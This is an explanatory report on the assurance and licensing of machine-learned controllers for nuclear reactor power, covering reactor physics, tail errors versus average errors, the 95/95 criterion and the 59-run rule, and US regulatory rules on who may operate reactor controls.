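# Assurance of machine-learned controllers for nuclear reactor power: tolerance limits, worst-case errors and reproducible behaviour

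## How reactor power is adjusted and what a learned controller would do

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, and the rest of the plant turns that heat into electricity. To change the plant's output, operators and fairly simple automatic equipment today change how many atoms split each second, mostly by moving neutron-absorbing rods and adjusting the boron dissolved in the cooling water. A learned controller would take over some of that work. It would learn its rule for choosing actions from data, or from trial and error in a simulator, instead of using a rule written by an engineer.

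Most plants run at steady full power, which makes the controller's job easy. Running this way also makes the best use of the money spent on building them, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Non-baseload Operation in Nuclear Power Plants* (2018). The same report describes a growing need for load following, which means changing a plant's output to match demand on the grid, partly because wind and solar output varies. SNETP's *Load following capabilities of nuclear power plants* (2020), a European factsheet, points out that French and German plants followed load for decades, always subject to a safety assessment and the regulator's approval (Germany has since closed its reactors). NEA News, the bulletin of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, reported in 2011 that European utilities want a plant to cycle daily between 50% and 100% of its rated power, at 3 to 5% of rated power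 per minute. At that rate the change takes 10 to 17 minutes, after which the core needs about two days to settle.

### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split, giving off heat and a few new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. Engineers track this chain reaction with the multiplication factor *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power holds steady when *k* = 1. Reactivity, ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures how far *k* is from 1. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

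A generation of neutrons lasts only about a ten-thousandth of a second, so one might expect any imbalance to run away at once. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a reactor with *k* = 1.0001 would double its power in about 0.7 seconds. No rod mechanism could keep up with that for long. What saves the situation is that a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65%, arrive late. They come from the radioactive decay of fission products, on average some 12.6 seconds after the fission. The IAEA's *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019), a training text, gives the time τ in which power grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7):

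τ = ℓ/ρ + (β − ρ)/(λρ)

Here ℓ is the prompt generation time (0.0001 seconds), β is the delayed share (0.0065) and λ is the rate at which the sources of the delayed neutrons decay (about 0.1 per second). With *k* = 1.0001, the first term is 1 second and the second is 640 seconds, so power doubles in about 444 seconds. Ordinary machinery and people can respond within that time, which is over seven minutes.

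Power changes slowly only while ρ stays well below β. Once ρ reaches β, the prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction, and power grows by a factor of *e* in around 15 milliseconds. β also changes as the fuel ages. In the IAEA's example, it falls from 0.0070 with fresh fuel to 0.0054 at the end of the fuel's life, as plutonium builds up. The same added reactivity therefore has a stronger effect in an older core, so a control rule learned from fresh-fuel data would be somewhat wrong by the time of refuelling.

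### Rods, boron and temperature

The most common power reactor is the pressurized water reactor, in which high-pressure water carries heat out of the core without boiling. The water also slows neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium.

Control rods contain materials that absorb neutrons. In this kind of reactor they enter from the top, and power responds to their movement within seconds. A given movement has the most effect where neutrons are plentiful, and less where a nearby rod has already absorbed many of them. Adding boron to the water, as boric acid, lowers reactivity slowly and evenly throughout the core, and diluting it raises reactivity in the same way. The US Department of Energy (DOE) training module *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* describes boron as mainly a way to offset the burning of fuel and the build-up of neutron-absorbing waste, and notes that it leaves the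 power more evenly spread than rods do.

Temperature changes affect reactor power without any command. As fuel heats up, it immediately captures more neutrons without splitting. Hotter water is less dense and slows neutrons less well, but this effect is delayed until the heat reaches the water. In most designs, both effects oppose a rise in power.

A rod position does not correspond simply to a power level. Inserting the rods to reduce power from 100% to 50% makes reactivity negative. Power falls, the fuel and water cool, and the cooling adds reactivity until the total returns to zero and the power settles. A controller has to get this balance right, and it has to do so even though the balance then starts to shift.

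### Xenon and the shape of the power

It moves because of xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons extremely well. About 5% of the xenon comes directly from fission, and the other 95% comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours. While the reactor runs steadily, neutron absorption removes about four-fifths of the xenon that is lost, and decay removes the rest.

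When a reactor's power is cut from 100% to 50%, the neutron flux that destroys xenon drops at once, but iodine left from full-power operation keeps decaying into xenon at the old rate. Xenon therefore rises, peaks seven to eight hours after the cut, and takes 50 to 60 hours to reach its new level, according to the DOE. When power is raised from 50% to 100%, xenon falls for four to six hours, then climbs until two days after the increase. To hold power constant after a cut, operators must keep withdrawing rods or diluting boron for hours and later reverse those changes. A plant that changes its output every day never reaches xenon equilibrium. Its response at noon depends on its power levels the previous night and the day before, so a controller that reads only the present power does not have enough information.

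Xenon also disturbs the shape of the power. If the top of the core runs a little hot, the extra neutrons there burn off xenon, which lets the top run hotter still, while xenon gathers at the bottom. Hours later the extra iodine at the top has become xenon, and the pattern reverses. Such oscillations have a period of about 15 hours, and the DOE module warns that they can change local power by a factor of three or more with little change in the total. A meter showing total power would look fine throughout. (Strongly negative temperature feedback damps the swings, which is one reason designers want it.)

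Engineers watch the shape through the axial offset:

axial offset = (power in top half − power in bottom half) / total power

A core making 48% of its power in the top half and 52% in the bottom has an axial offset of −4%. Control rods enter from the top, so using them to lower total power also shifts power towards the bottom. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), a study by the reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay, sets the axial offset limit for its simulated plant at 5 percentage points either side of a reference value. With a reference of zero, a 48/52 split is acceptable, but 47/53 is a violation even if total power exactly matches grid demand.

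### What acts when power drifts

When demand falls in the evening, the turbine draws less steam, so less heat leaves the cooling water and the water warms. The power control system, the equipment that holds or changes power in normal operation, compares the water's temperature with the value appropriate for the turbine's load and moves the control rods to reduce the difference. In the plant that Beja-Battais and colleagues model, this happens automatically, while the operator decides when to add or dilute boron. The operator also handles what the rod loop does not correct, such as a slow drift in axial offset, and can shut the reactor down by hand.

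The protection system is separate equipment and does not hold power at a target. It compares measured quantities with fixed settings and triggers the insertion of all the rods when any quantity passes its setting. The settings lie short of the safety limits, such as the fuel temperature at which damage may begin. Inserting all the rods in this way is called a scram, and it takes four seconds in one of the IAEA's simulator exercises. Radioactive decay continues to heat the core afterwards, at first at about 6% of full power.

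A learned controller of the kind researchers now propose would be part of the power control system and would leave the protection system unchanged. Its mistakes could still matter, even though the protection system could end a bad one with a scram. I think most safety engineers would agree, and the physics supports this view.

A scram takes the plant off the grid, and xenon then builds up for about ten hours, sometimes enough to prevent a restart. More seriously, the analysis behind the protection settings assumes that the plant was within its normal operating limits when the event began. A controller that lets the core move outside those limits weakens the argument that the protection system will act in time.

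### Controllers in use

The most widely used method of industrial control is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loop. It takes the error, which is the gap between the target and the measurement, and adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes three constants, and the finished rule is a single readable line. But the loop contains no model of the reactor, so it cannot anticipate the effects of xenon.

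In model predictive control, a computer takes the plant's current state at each step, uses equations to predict the effects of various commands, and picks the best sequence that breaks no stated limit. It carries out the beginning of that sequence, then repeats the process from the new state. The version in Beja-Battais and colleagues looks 30 minutes ahead and chooses three boron or dilution commands, each lasting ten minutes. It minimises the squared distance of the axial offset from its reference and treats the 5-point band as a hard limit. Xenon takes much longer than 30 minutes to peak, so the method handles it by recalculating often from an up-to-date estimate.

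Automatic control of reactor power is therefore not new. Framatome's *Advanced Load Following Control* (2025) is a sales document for a fully automated load-following system for pressurized water reactors. A learned controller differs in where its rule comes from and in how hard that rule is to inspect.

### Three ways to obtain a learned controller

One way to train a controller is to have it imitate an expert, which may itself be a computer program. Beja-Battais and colleagues used their predictive controller as the expert, ran it through 260 simulated periods of 48 hours, and recorded about 80,000 pairs of plant state and expert command. They then trained a neural network (a large adjustable formula) to reproduce the commands from the states. With copying alone, small errors carry the plant into states that the expert never visited, for which the network has no examples. The researchers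 therefore also ran each trained network and recorded what the expert would have done in the states it reached, which added 100 more 48-hour periods of data.

The network's advantage is that it computes each decision almost instantly. That advantage is modest here, because the expert needed only about six minutes of computing for 48 hours of operation, or roughly a second or less per decision.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller without an expert. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, cite several studies in which controllers trained this way tracked power changes better than fixed PID loops. They also note that the method needs a great many trials, that small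 changes in the reward can alter the result, and that a controller trained for one reactor may not work on another. Nobody would run the trials on a working plant, so the method depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Lee and colleagues took a third approach, training a small language model with 360 million parameters to write rod commands as text. They used a simulator to generate up to 100,000 training examples, each containing eight numbers: the starting power, the target power, and six that set the positions, timing and speed of the rods. They first trained the model on only the six rod numbers, so that it learned what a valid command looks like. They then trained it to match commands to changes in power.

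The researchers call their test closed-loop, but a control engineer might object to the term. The model issues one command, the simulator runs to a fixed time, and the model receives no feedback with which to correct the command, whereas a PID loop makes corrections continually. Like many language models, this one samples its output from probabilities, so the same request can produce different commands unless the developers fix the sampling. This affects reproducibility, which means that the same inputs and the same software version give the same command every time.

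### Acting and proposing

A trained network can command the rods or boron pumps directly, or it can suggest a command to a separate controller or an operator, who makes the final decision. Beja-Battais and colleagues tried both direct control and suggestions to a predictive controller, using the same networks. When the network made suggestions, the predictive controller used its output as a first guess, improved it and checked it against the axial offset limit. A poor output then mostly adds computing time rather than reaching the plant as a command. Having an operator decide helps only if the operator has the time and information to recognise a bad suggestion.

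### Mean, percentile and worst case

Training of the imitating kind pushes down an average error over many examples, so an average is the figure that researchers have readiest to hand. Suppose a controller makes ten power changes and misses its target by these amounts, in percent of full power, smallest first:

0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 5.6

The mean error is their sum divided by ten, which is 1.0. The 90th percentile, the value that 90% of the errors do not exceed, is 0.9. The worst-case error is 5.6. If the tolerance band, the acceptable range around the target, is plus or minus 5% of power, this controller failed once in ten attempts. A controller that missed by 1.0 every time would have the same mean error but would never have failed.

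Errors like the 5.6 are tail errors, the largest and rarest that a controller makes. The 5.6 is the worst of ten runs, and an eleventh run could produce a larger error. Without further assumptions, no number of runs can establish the largest error the controller could make across all the situations it might meet.

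## Why reactor limits make the largest errors count more than the average

Suppose a plant's power may not stray more than 5% from its target, and two controllers are candidates for the job. Controller A misses the target by 1% every time. Controller B misses by 0.5% in 98 adjustments out of 100 and by 12% in the other two. B's mean error is

(98 × 0.5 + 2 × 12) / 100 = 0.73%

which beats A's 1%. But B breaks the limit twice in every hundred adjustments, and A never breaks it. A plant that lowers its power every night and raises it every morning makes 730 adjustments a year, so B would break the limit about 15 times a year.

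Many training methods square the errors before averaging them, which gives large misses more weight. By this measure A is better, with a root-mean-square error of 1.0% against about 1.8% for B. But if B's two bad misses were 6% instead of 12%, B would be better, at 0.98%, and would still break the limit twice in a hundred adjustments. In any average, good adjustments offset bad ones. In a reactor they mostly don't, because an error does almost no harm up to some point, beyond which the harm rises steeply.

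### What the limits protect

The fuel in a water-cooled reactor consists of ceramic uranium pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes. These tubes, called cladding, are the first barrier that holds in the radioactive material. To protect the cladding, the US rule *10 CFR 50 App A* (General Design Criterion 10) requires designers to leave enough margin that the fuel's design limits "are not exceeded during any condition of normal operation", including disturbances that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a sudden stop of the turbine.

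The criterion applies to the core and to its coolant, control and protection systems, so it covers the equipment that a learned controller would join. Because it applies under "any condition", good average performance does not make up for exceeding a limit once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a fuel rod as failed once it leaks, however smoothly the reactor runs the rest of the time.

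Applicants may soon be able to depart from the General Design Criteria, including this one, without asking for an exemption. The NRC proposed this change in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which it released in July 2026 and opened for comment until the end of August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the same executive order. That rule concerns the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026).

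**Boiling.** In a pressurized water reactor, small bubbles on the cladding are useful. Each one carries heat away as it leaves, and cooler water fills its place. If the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles seem to crowd together until liquid can no longer reach the metal, and a film of vapour insulates it. This is the boiling crisis. The cladding temperature jumps, and the rod may fail within a very short time, according to Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft by NRC staff. (The other common design, the boiling water reactor, has a milder version, in which a thin film of water on the rod dries out. Droplets in the steam still remove a good deal of heat, but a rod that stays dry eventually fails.)

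Operators limit how fast power may rise because a rapid increase can crack the fuel cladding. When power rises, the pellets swell faster than the cladding and press on it from inside. Iodine and other fission products can then attack the stretched metal and crack it. After weeks at low power, the cladding has crept inwards and settled around the smaller, cooler pellets, so a quick return to full power strains it more than the same increase would have done a day after power was reduced. As with xenon, the effect depends on the plant's history, in this case over several weeks. After refuelling, operators typically raise power by only a few percent an hour over the upper part of the range.

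**Total power.** A plant's licence caps the heat that the reactor may produce. Because the reading fluctuates, US operators aim to keep its average over about two hours at or below the cap, but they may never deliberately exceed the cap. An overshoot of 12 points lasting ten minutes adds only one point to a two-hour average, so one of B's worst misses would barely show in that average.

A controller's errors also affect how close to the cap an owner can run the reactor. If A always ends 1% too high, the owner can set its target at 99%. If B's large misses are overshoots, its target would have to be 88% for every adjustment to end at or below 100%. On a 1,000-megawatt plant, the owner would lose 10 megawatts with A and 120 with B, nearly all of it because of two adjustments in a hundred.

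**Power distribution.** The cap on total power doesn't protect a fuel rod that produces more than its share. With an axial offset of +10%, the top half of the core makes 55% of the power, a tenth more than with an even split. The fuel analysis assumes that the offset stays within a set band. If it leaves the band, the plant may have to reduce power until the offset returns.

### How measurement uncertainty uses up the margin

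Controllers and protection systems act on readings that contain small errors. US regulations require a shutdown setting that stops an abnormal event before it reaches a safety limit, and NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) describes how to allow for these errors.

Suppose the safety analysis shows that the fuel survives if the shutdown signal comes before power passes 118% of full power. Engineers must put the setting below 118%, because the true power may be 122% when the instrument reads 118%. To find how far below, they combine the possible errors in the reading. Independent random errors are seldom all in the same direction, so engineers commonly take the square root of the sum of their squares. Random errors of 3% and 4% then combine to 5%. Engineers add an error that is always in the same direction, say 2%, in full. The total is 7%, so the setting can be no higher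 than 111%. In many pressurized water reactors the actual setting is about 109%.

How engineers add up errors can matter as much as the instruments. The NRC gives the example of a sensor that is recalibrated every 24 months and whose maker allows for a drift of 0.25% of its range every six months. The total allowance over the four periods is 1.0% if the drifts are added directly, but 0.5% if they are treated as independent. The NRC and the industry discussed for years which method was right.

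Plants did not always leave this margin. According to the setpoint standard from the instrumentation society ISA (2000), some early settings were equal to the limit. Others were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them beyond it, and the automatic shutdown on that quantity could no longer work. The NRC also acknowledges that past settings may have let plants run outside their permitted operating conditions.

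Uncertainty also costs reactor owners money in normal operation. For decades, US owners had to analyse emergency core cooling as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for error in measuring that power. Since 2000, owners who fit more precise flow meters have been able to claim back part of that 2%, and utilities have bought the meters so that they can sell the extra electricity.

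With a shutdown setting of 109%, a plant at full power has a margin of nine percentage points. Measurement noise and ordinary disturbances use some of that margin, and the controller's errors have to fit within the rest. Controller A needs one point, while controller B needs twelve, which is more than the entire margin.

### The 95/95 criterion

Because no number of measurements can establish the worst case, regulators often accept the 95/95 criterion, which requires engineers to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of outcomes satisfy a limit. The confidence level accounts for the chance that an unusually favourable sample led them to overestimate that share.

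For shutdown settings, the criterion applies to each random error in the instrument. The industry standard that the NRC endorses first included it in 2018, and earlier editions gave no figure. When there are too few measurements for statistical analysis, engineers must choose a bounding value and document their reasons.

To assess the margin to the boiling crisis, analysts divide the heat flux (heat per unit of surface) that would trigger the crisis at a point on a rod by the actual heat flux there, and repeat this throughout the fuel. In an example from Kaizer and colleagues, even a small test bundle of 25 rods has 1,728 such points. The margin depends on the point closest to the crisis, so a core with a safe average ratio can still have one rod about to fail.

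If the model that predicts the crisis were exact, any ratio above 1 would do. Suppose instead that 100 experiments compare measured with predicted values, and that measured divided by predicted averages 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the results follow a bell curve, and if analysts knew its mean and width exactly, 95% of results would lie above 1.00 − 1.645 × 0.08. They have only 100 results, so standard tables raise the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.927 to give 95% confidence:

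1.00 − 1.927 × 0.08 = 0.846, and 1 / 0.846 = 1.18

The lowest ratio in the core must therefore stay above 1.18. More experiments would bring the multiplier down and release some of the margin.

In pressurized water reactors, the 95/95 criterion normally applies to the hottest rod. Boiling water reactors normally use a different test, under which at least 99.9% of the rods must avoid the crisis. In a core of 50,000 rods, that allows up to 50 to reach it.

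These boiling models are mostly fitted to data. Kaizer and colleagues call them semi-empirical and write that nobody should use them outside the range of their validation data. So for decades the NRC has accepted models fitted to data in its safety analysis, within the range that experiments have covered.

### Where 59 runs come from

The calculation with 1.927 assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but a controller's errors need not do so. B's errors have a mean of 0.73% and a standard deviation of 1.61%. On a bell curve with those values, about one error in 250 would exceed 5%, but one in 50 of B's errors does. An error of 12% would be seven standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible on a bell curve.

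Another method, which goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s, makes no assumption about the shape. Engineers run the controller *n* times under randomly chosen conditions and accept it only if every run stays within the limit. Suppose the controller is just bad enough to deserve rejection, so that only 95% of its runs are good. The chance that all *n* runs come out good anyway is 0.95 to the power *n*. For 95% confidence, that chance of being fooled must be no more than 5%, so *n* has to satisfy

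1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4. The confidence is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59, so 59 runs without a failure meet the 95/95 criterion. This rule holds only if the runs are independent and their conditions match those the plant will meet. For example, 59 runs with fresh fuel give little evidence of how the controller will perform with fuel near the end of its life.

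Controller B has about a 30% chance of passing this test, because the probability that 59 runs in a row miss all its bad adjustments is 0.98 to the power 59. A pass would be correct, since 98% of B's adjustments stay within the limit and the criterion requires 95%. A controller that only just met the criterion could break the limit in one adjustment out of twenty, or about 36 times a year on the plant that changes power twice a day. The size of those breaches would not affect the result either, because a miss of 5.1% and a miss of 50% both count as one failure.

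The 95/95 standard is still reasonable where the NRC uses it. In the boiling analysis, the 5% is doubt about a model's prediction when the hottest rod has reached its limit, which happens, if at all, in an uncommon disturbance. The plant spends nearly all its time well short of that point. If the same figure is applied to a controller's adjustments, the 5% becomes the rate at which breaches happen in routine operation. Offering 59 clean runs as evidence for a learned controller therefore uses the NRC's standard without the margins that accompany it in fuel analysis.

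### Whether the protection system makes large errors harmless

A good objection is that tail errors cost only money. Engineers choose the shutdown settings so that the reactor shuts down before an excursion does damage, as ISA (2000) explains in its recommended practice on setpoints. If B starts an overshoot at full power that would reach 112%, the protection system drops the rods at 109% and the fuel is undamaged. The owner loses a day or two of sales while xenon decays and the plant restarts. If money is the only loss, a regulator can leave it to the owner to decide whether B is worth having.

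The objection is wrong to treat a shutdown as free of risk. Risk analysts estimate how often serious failures will occur by multiplying how often a plant needs its safety equipment by the chance that the equipment fails when needed. If a plant has one unplanned shutdown a year, and either the rods or the cooling that must follow fails in one shutdown out of 100,000, the expected interval between serious failures is 100,000 years. Installing B would add about seven shutdowns a year, assuming that its large misses are overshoots and counting only the 365 morning increases to full power. The expected interval would then drop to about 12,000 years. These figures are invented, but at any failure rate, about eight times as many shutdowns bring about eight times the risk, even though the protection system is as reliable as before.

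Defence in depth gives a second reason. This is the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection, each sound without the others. The drifting instruments that ISA described had disabled the automatic shutdown without anyone intending it, and a plant can run for a long time without needing that shutdown. During that time, a controller that stays within limits protects the fuel. With B, the plant would depend on the faulty setting within weeks. Criterion 10 fits this principle because it applies to control systems as well as to the protection system.

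Some excursions can damage fuel without causing a shutdown. Suppose a plant has run at 50% power for several weeks and grid operators request 80%. B quickly overshoots to 92%. That is far below the 109% high-power shutdown setting, so it does not trigger that setting, but the cladding can crack because power has risen far and fast after a long period at low power. Xenon oscillations raise a similar concern, though many pressurized water reactors reduce part of that risk by lowering one of their shutdown settings when the axial offset grows. Preventing cracks from fast power increases is mostly left to the operating limits, which a controller has to stay within.

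Still, the objection holds for many errors. If B undershot by 12% instead, the plant would sell less electricity for a while, but the fuel would usually be in no danger as long as power was raised back gently. The boiling limit is also deliberately conservative. As Kaizer and colleagues point out, a rod that crosses it may not heat up enough to weaken or melt, so a brief breach need not cause a leak. And an overshoot from low power, on fuel that ran at full power the day before, may stay well within every fuel limit.

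Even for overshoots that end in a shutdown, the objection can hold if they are rare enough. A controller that caused one extra shutdown in ten years would add a tenth to the demands on a plant that already has one a year, and an owner might reasonably call that a matter of money. To achieve that rate with one increase to full power each morning, the controller could fail no more than once in about 3,650 attempts. Fifty-nine clean runs are far too few to show a rate that low, which would take thousands more.

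## What the law and the regulators require before a machine may change reactor power

The NRC has no rule specific to AI, so an owner who wants to install a learned controller in the United States has to work out from general nuclear law how much evidence is enough. That law restricts who may operate a reactor's controls and determines when an owner needs permission to change equipment. It includes a few numbers, but none of them is an accuracy requirement for a controller.

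### Who may operate the controls

The basic rule is in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets conditions for reactor licences. Under paragraph (i), quoted here from an archived NRC copy, an owner "may not permit the manipulation of the controls of any facility by anyone" who lacks an operator's licence. The exceptions are narrow and mostly concern trainees working beside a licensed operator. Because the paragraph covers "any facility", it applies to university research reactors, such as Purdue's, as well as power stations.

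The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines controls as mechanisms "the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". That clearly includes the control rods. In a pressurized water reactor, it also seems to include the equipment that adds or dilutes boron.

Paragraph (j) requires that staff operate other equipment that may affect reactivity or power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. Such equipment includes the turbine's steam valves. When they open wider, the turbine draws more steam, the cooling water returns to the core colder, and reactor power rises even though nobody has moved a control rod. Paragraph (k) adds that a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

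These rules all restrict people. Automatic loops have moved control rods for decades while a licensed operator watched, and the NRC treats such a loop as equipment that the operator uses. A neural network that moves the rods towards a target set by the operator fits the same pattern, so paragraph (i) gives no obvious ground for refusing it. But the paragraph also gives the network's developer little help, because it contains no test that a controller could pass.

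Consent is harder to define. The regulation doesn't specify how much an operator has to understand in order to consent. An operator who leaves a PID loop switched on can predict roughly what it will do next, because it responds to a visible error in a fixed way. If a trained network adjusts the turbine valves along with the rods, the operator may know that it is running but be unable to predict its next command.

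### Why a signal from the grid is different

Suppose demand falls and the plant should drop to 80% power. If the operator enters 80% as the new target and an automatic controller moves the rods, a licensed person has made the decision. If the grid company's computer sends the target directly to the plant and the power changes automatically, no licensed person has made the decision.

K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this second arrangement as not currently allowed under section 50.54. The section doesn't mention load following, but the obstacle is in paragraphs (i) and (j). A grid dispatcher has no reactor operator's licence. If the dispatcher's signal moves the rods, the dispatcher is in effect manipulating the controls. If it moves the turbine valves, the dispatcher is changing the reactor's power without an operator's consent to that change.

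The NRC doesn't seem to have thought that an operator could satisfy paragraph (j) by switching the plant to remote dispatch and so consenting to everything that follows until switching it back. When it later wrote a rule that does permit load following, it expressly suspended that rule's counterpart to paragraph (j), which would have been unnecessary if standing consent already satisfied it.

US plants can still vary their output. The Columbia plant in Washington State has long reduced power when the region's dams produce plenty of electricity. The grid company requests the reduction, and licensed operators decide whether to agree and, if they do, make the change themselves. French reactors, by contrast, can adjust their output by a few percent in response to an automatic signal from the grid operator.

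Under US law, a learned controller in an existing plant may hold a power target that an operator has chosen, but it may not take one directly from the grid. This removes some of the controller's commercial appeal, though perhaps less than it first seems, because most large power changes follow a schedule that an operator could approve in advance. The plant does lose the ability to respond to the grid minute by minute.

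An owner can ask the NRC for an exemption, and the NRC's position may change. K&L Gates report that in April 2025 the NRC named guidance on load following under its older licensing rules as a potential future action. A broader proposal from September 2026 would apply to both existing and new plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the proposal's main changes, but does not list load following.

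### What Part 53 permits

Part 53, a new and voluntary route to a reactor licence, allows load following. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Only this route has provisions on load following, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) points out. The US plants running today are licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52, so they do not benefit from it directly.

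In Part 53, as K&L Gates quote it, load following means that a plant adjusts its own output to expected demand because of "externally originated instructions or signals". The conditions are in section 53.740(f), which eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* gives in full. Load following is lawful if at least one of three things can refuse a demand at once, whenever meeting it could make the plant unsafe or the state of the equipment rules it out:

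- an automatic protection system with settings stricter than the ones the plant otherwise relies on for protection
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Since one of these is enough, no human has to be able to refuse. This is a large change for a US reactor rule. Section 53.740(e), the counterpart of the old paragraph (j), normally requires a licensed person to monitor the plant while anyone operates other equipment that affects reactivity, but it does not apply during load following. Unlicensed people are still banned from manipulating the controls themselves, and the owner must still keep to an approved staffing plan.

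The first option can be expensive. Suppose a plant's protection system normally shuts the reactor down at 109% of full power, and the owner sets a stricter limit of 104% for periods of load following. If the protection system responds to a bad request with a full shutdown, the plant goes off the grid, with the cost and added risk of any other unplanned shutdown. If a control system or an operator rejects the request instead, the plant can stay at its present power.

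The second option reads only "An automated control system" and doesn't require this system to be separate from the one that follows the load. On its face, a learned controller could therefore both carry out the grid's requests and decide which to refuse. If its estimate of the core's state were wrong, it would probably do both jobs badly at once. The NRC could still object when it reviews a particular design, and a careful applicant would place the power to refuse outside the learned controller.

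A bigger gap is that Section 53.740(f) guards against unsafe requests, but a learned controller's tail errors can occur while it is carrying out safe ones. When controller B overshot to 92% after weeks at 50%, the grid demand was only 80%. If the owner's fuel analysis allowed 80%, there was no reason to refuse the request. The load-following conditions don't address how the controller carries out a request, so protection against that kind of error has to come from the plant's other limits and from the NRC's review of the design.

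It is also unclear whether the definition covers a controller that acts without a request from the grid. A network could learn from past demand, the time of day and the weather when to lower power in the evening. If a weather forecast doesn't count as an externally originated signal, this controller falls outside the definition, and its owner would have to justify it under the ordinary rules, which look stricter.

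In an emergency, Part 53 lets an owner depart from a licence condition when public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would protect people as well, but a senior or generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. Generally licensed operators are a new category, for plants that count as "self-reliant" in limiting the harm from an accident. A controller could recommend a brief breach of its limits if it calculated that this was the safest course, but it could not lawfully carry out the breach without that approval.

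Part 53 also gives more weight to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each chain of failures will occur. According to K&L Gates, this analysis mostly supplements fixed requirements under the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment counts as important to safety. A low calculated risk would mean lighter requirements, which could help the developer of a learned controller. But the calculation needs a failure rate for the controller, and there is no agreed way to assign one to a trained network.

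### Microreactors

Microreactors, which produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts, are the most obvious use for automatic control. Developers want to put them in remote communities, on military bases and in other places with a weak grid or none. A reactor that is a settlement's only source of power has to follow the settlement's demand, and employing a full shift of operators to produce a few megawatts would be expensive.

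The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May, proposed a separate licensing route, Part 57, for microreactors and reactors of comparable risk. Its summary of major provisions focuses on licensing many reactors quickly and doesn't mention remote or autonomous operation. A separate subpart covers operator licensing and human factors. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. On 22 October the NRC finalised the rule on test data from demonstration reactors, which Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) described as the first major change since that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then.

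Other parts of the proposal would also affect learned controllers, perhaps more than intended. Applicants could write their own definition of "safety-related" equipment, propose which technical codes to use, and adjust quality assurance to each item's importance to safety. A developer could argue that a small reactor with strong temperature feedback stays safe whatever the power controller does, so the controller isn't safety-related and its software can be held to lighter standards. That argument may well be correct for some designs.

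The NRC expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application, which is a short time to judge an unfamiliar kind of evidence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, would concentrate on features that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy", which would surely include a trained network that controls reactor power.

### Putting a learned controller into an existing plant

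Most of the reactors that could use a learned controller soon are already running. Their owners can change equipment without asking the NRC first if the change passes the tests in section 50.59. An owner needs approval if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered in the plant's safety report, or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. The owner also needs approval if the change could cause an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any evaluated in the report.

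US practice gives few numbers, but it does give them for what counts as a minimal increase. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote guidance on section 50.59 in 2000, and the NRC has endorsed it. Under that guidance, an increase of up to 10% in the frequency of an accident or disturbance is acceptable without approval, as is a larger increase if the final frequency stays below one in a million per year. For equipment malfunctions, the limit is a doubling.

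If a plant has one unplanned shutdown a year, a controller that causes one more every ten years raises the frequency by 10%, which is just within the guidance. Controller B, which causes seven more a year, raises it by 700%, so its owner would have to ask the NRC, however small its average error.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would also let owners use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal. In other decisions, the agency already treats an added chance of core damage below one in a million per year as very small. Suppose, as before, that one shutdown in 100,000 leads to a serious failure, and treat each such failure as core damage. One extra shutdown in ten years then adds one in a million per year, which is right at that threshold. Controller B adds about seventy times as much. Either method would therefore separate a good controller from B, but the owner would first need to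 know how often the controller causes a shutdown, and neither method includes a way to find out.

A learned controller could fail the other tests in section 50.59 even if it almost never erred. In the plant that Beja-Battais and colleagues model, a fault in the automatic rod loop can withdraw rods, and an operator's mistake can dilute the boron, but no single fault causes both. If one network controlled both the rods and the boron, a single fault could do both at once. Unless the plant's safety report already covers that combination, the change creates a malfunction with a new result, and the owner needs approval.

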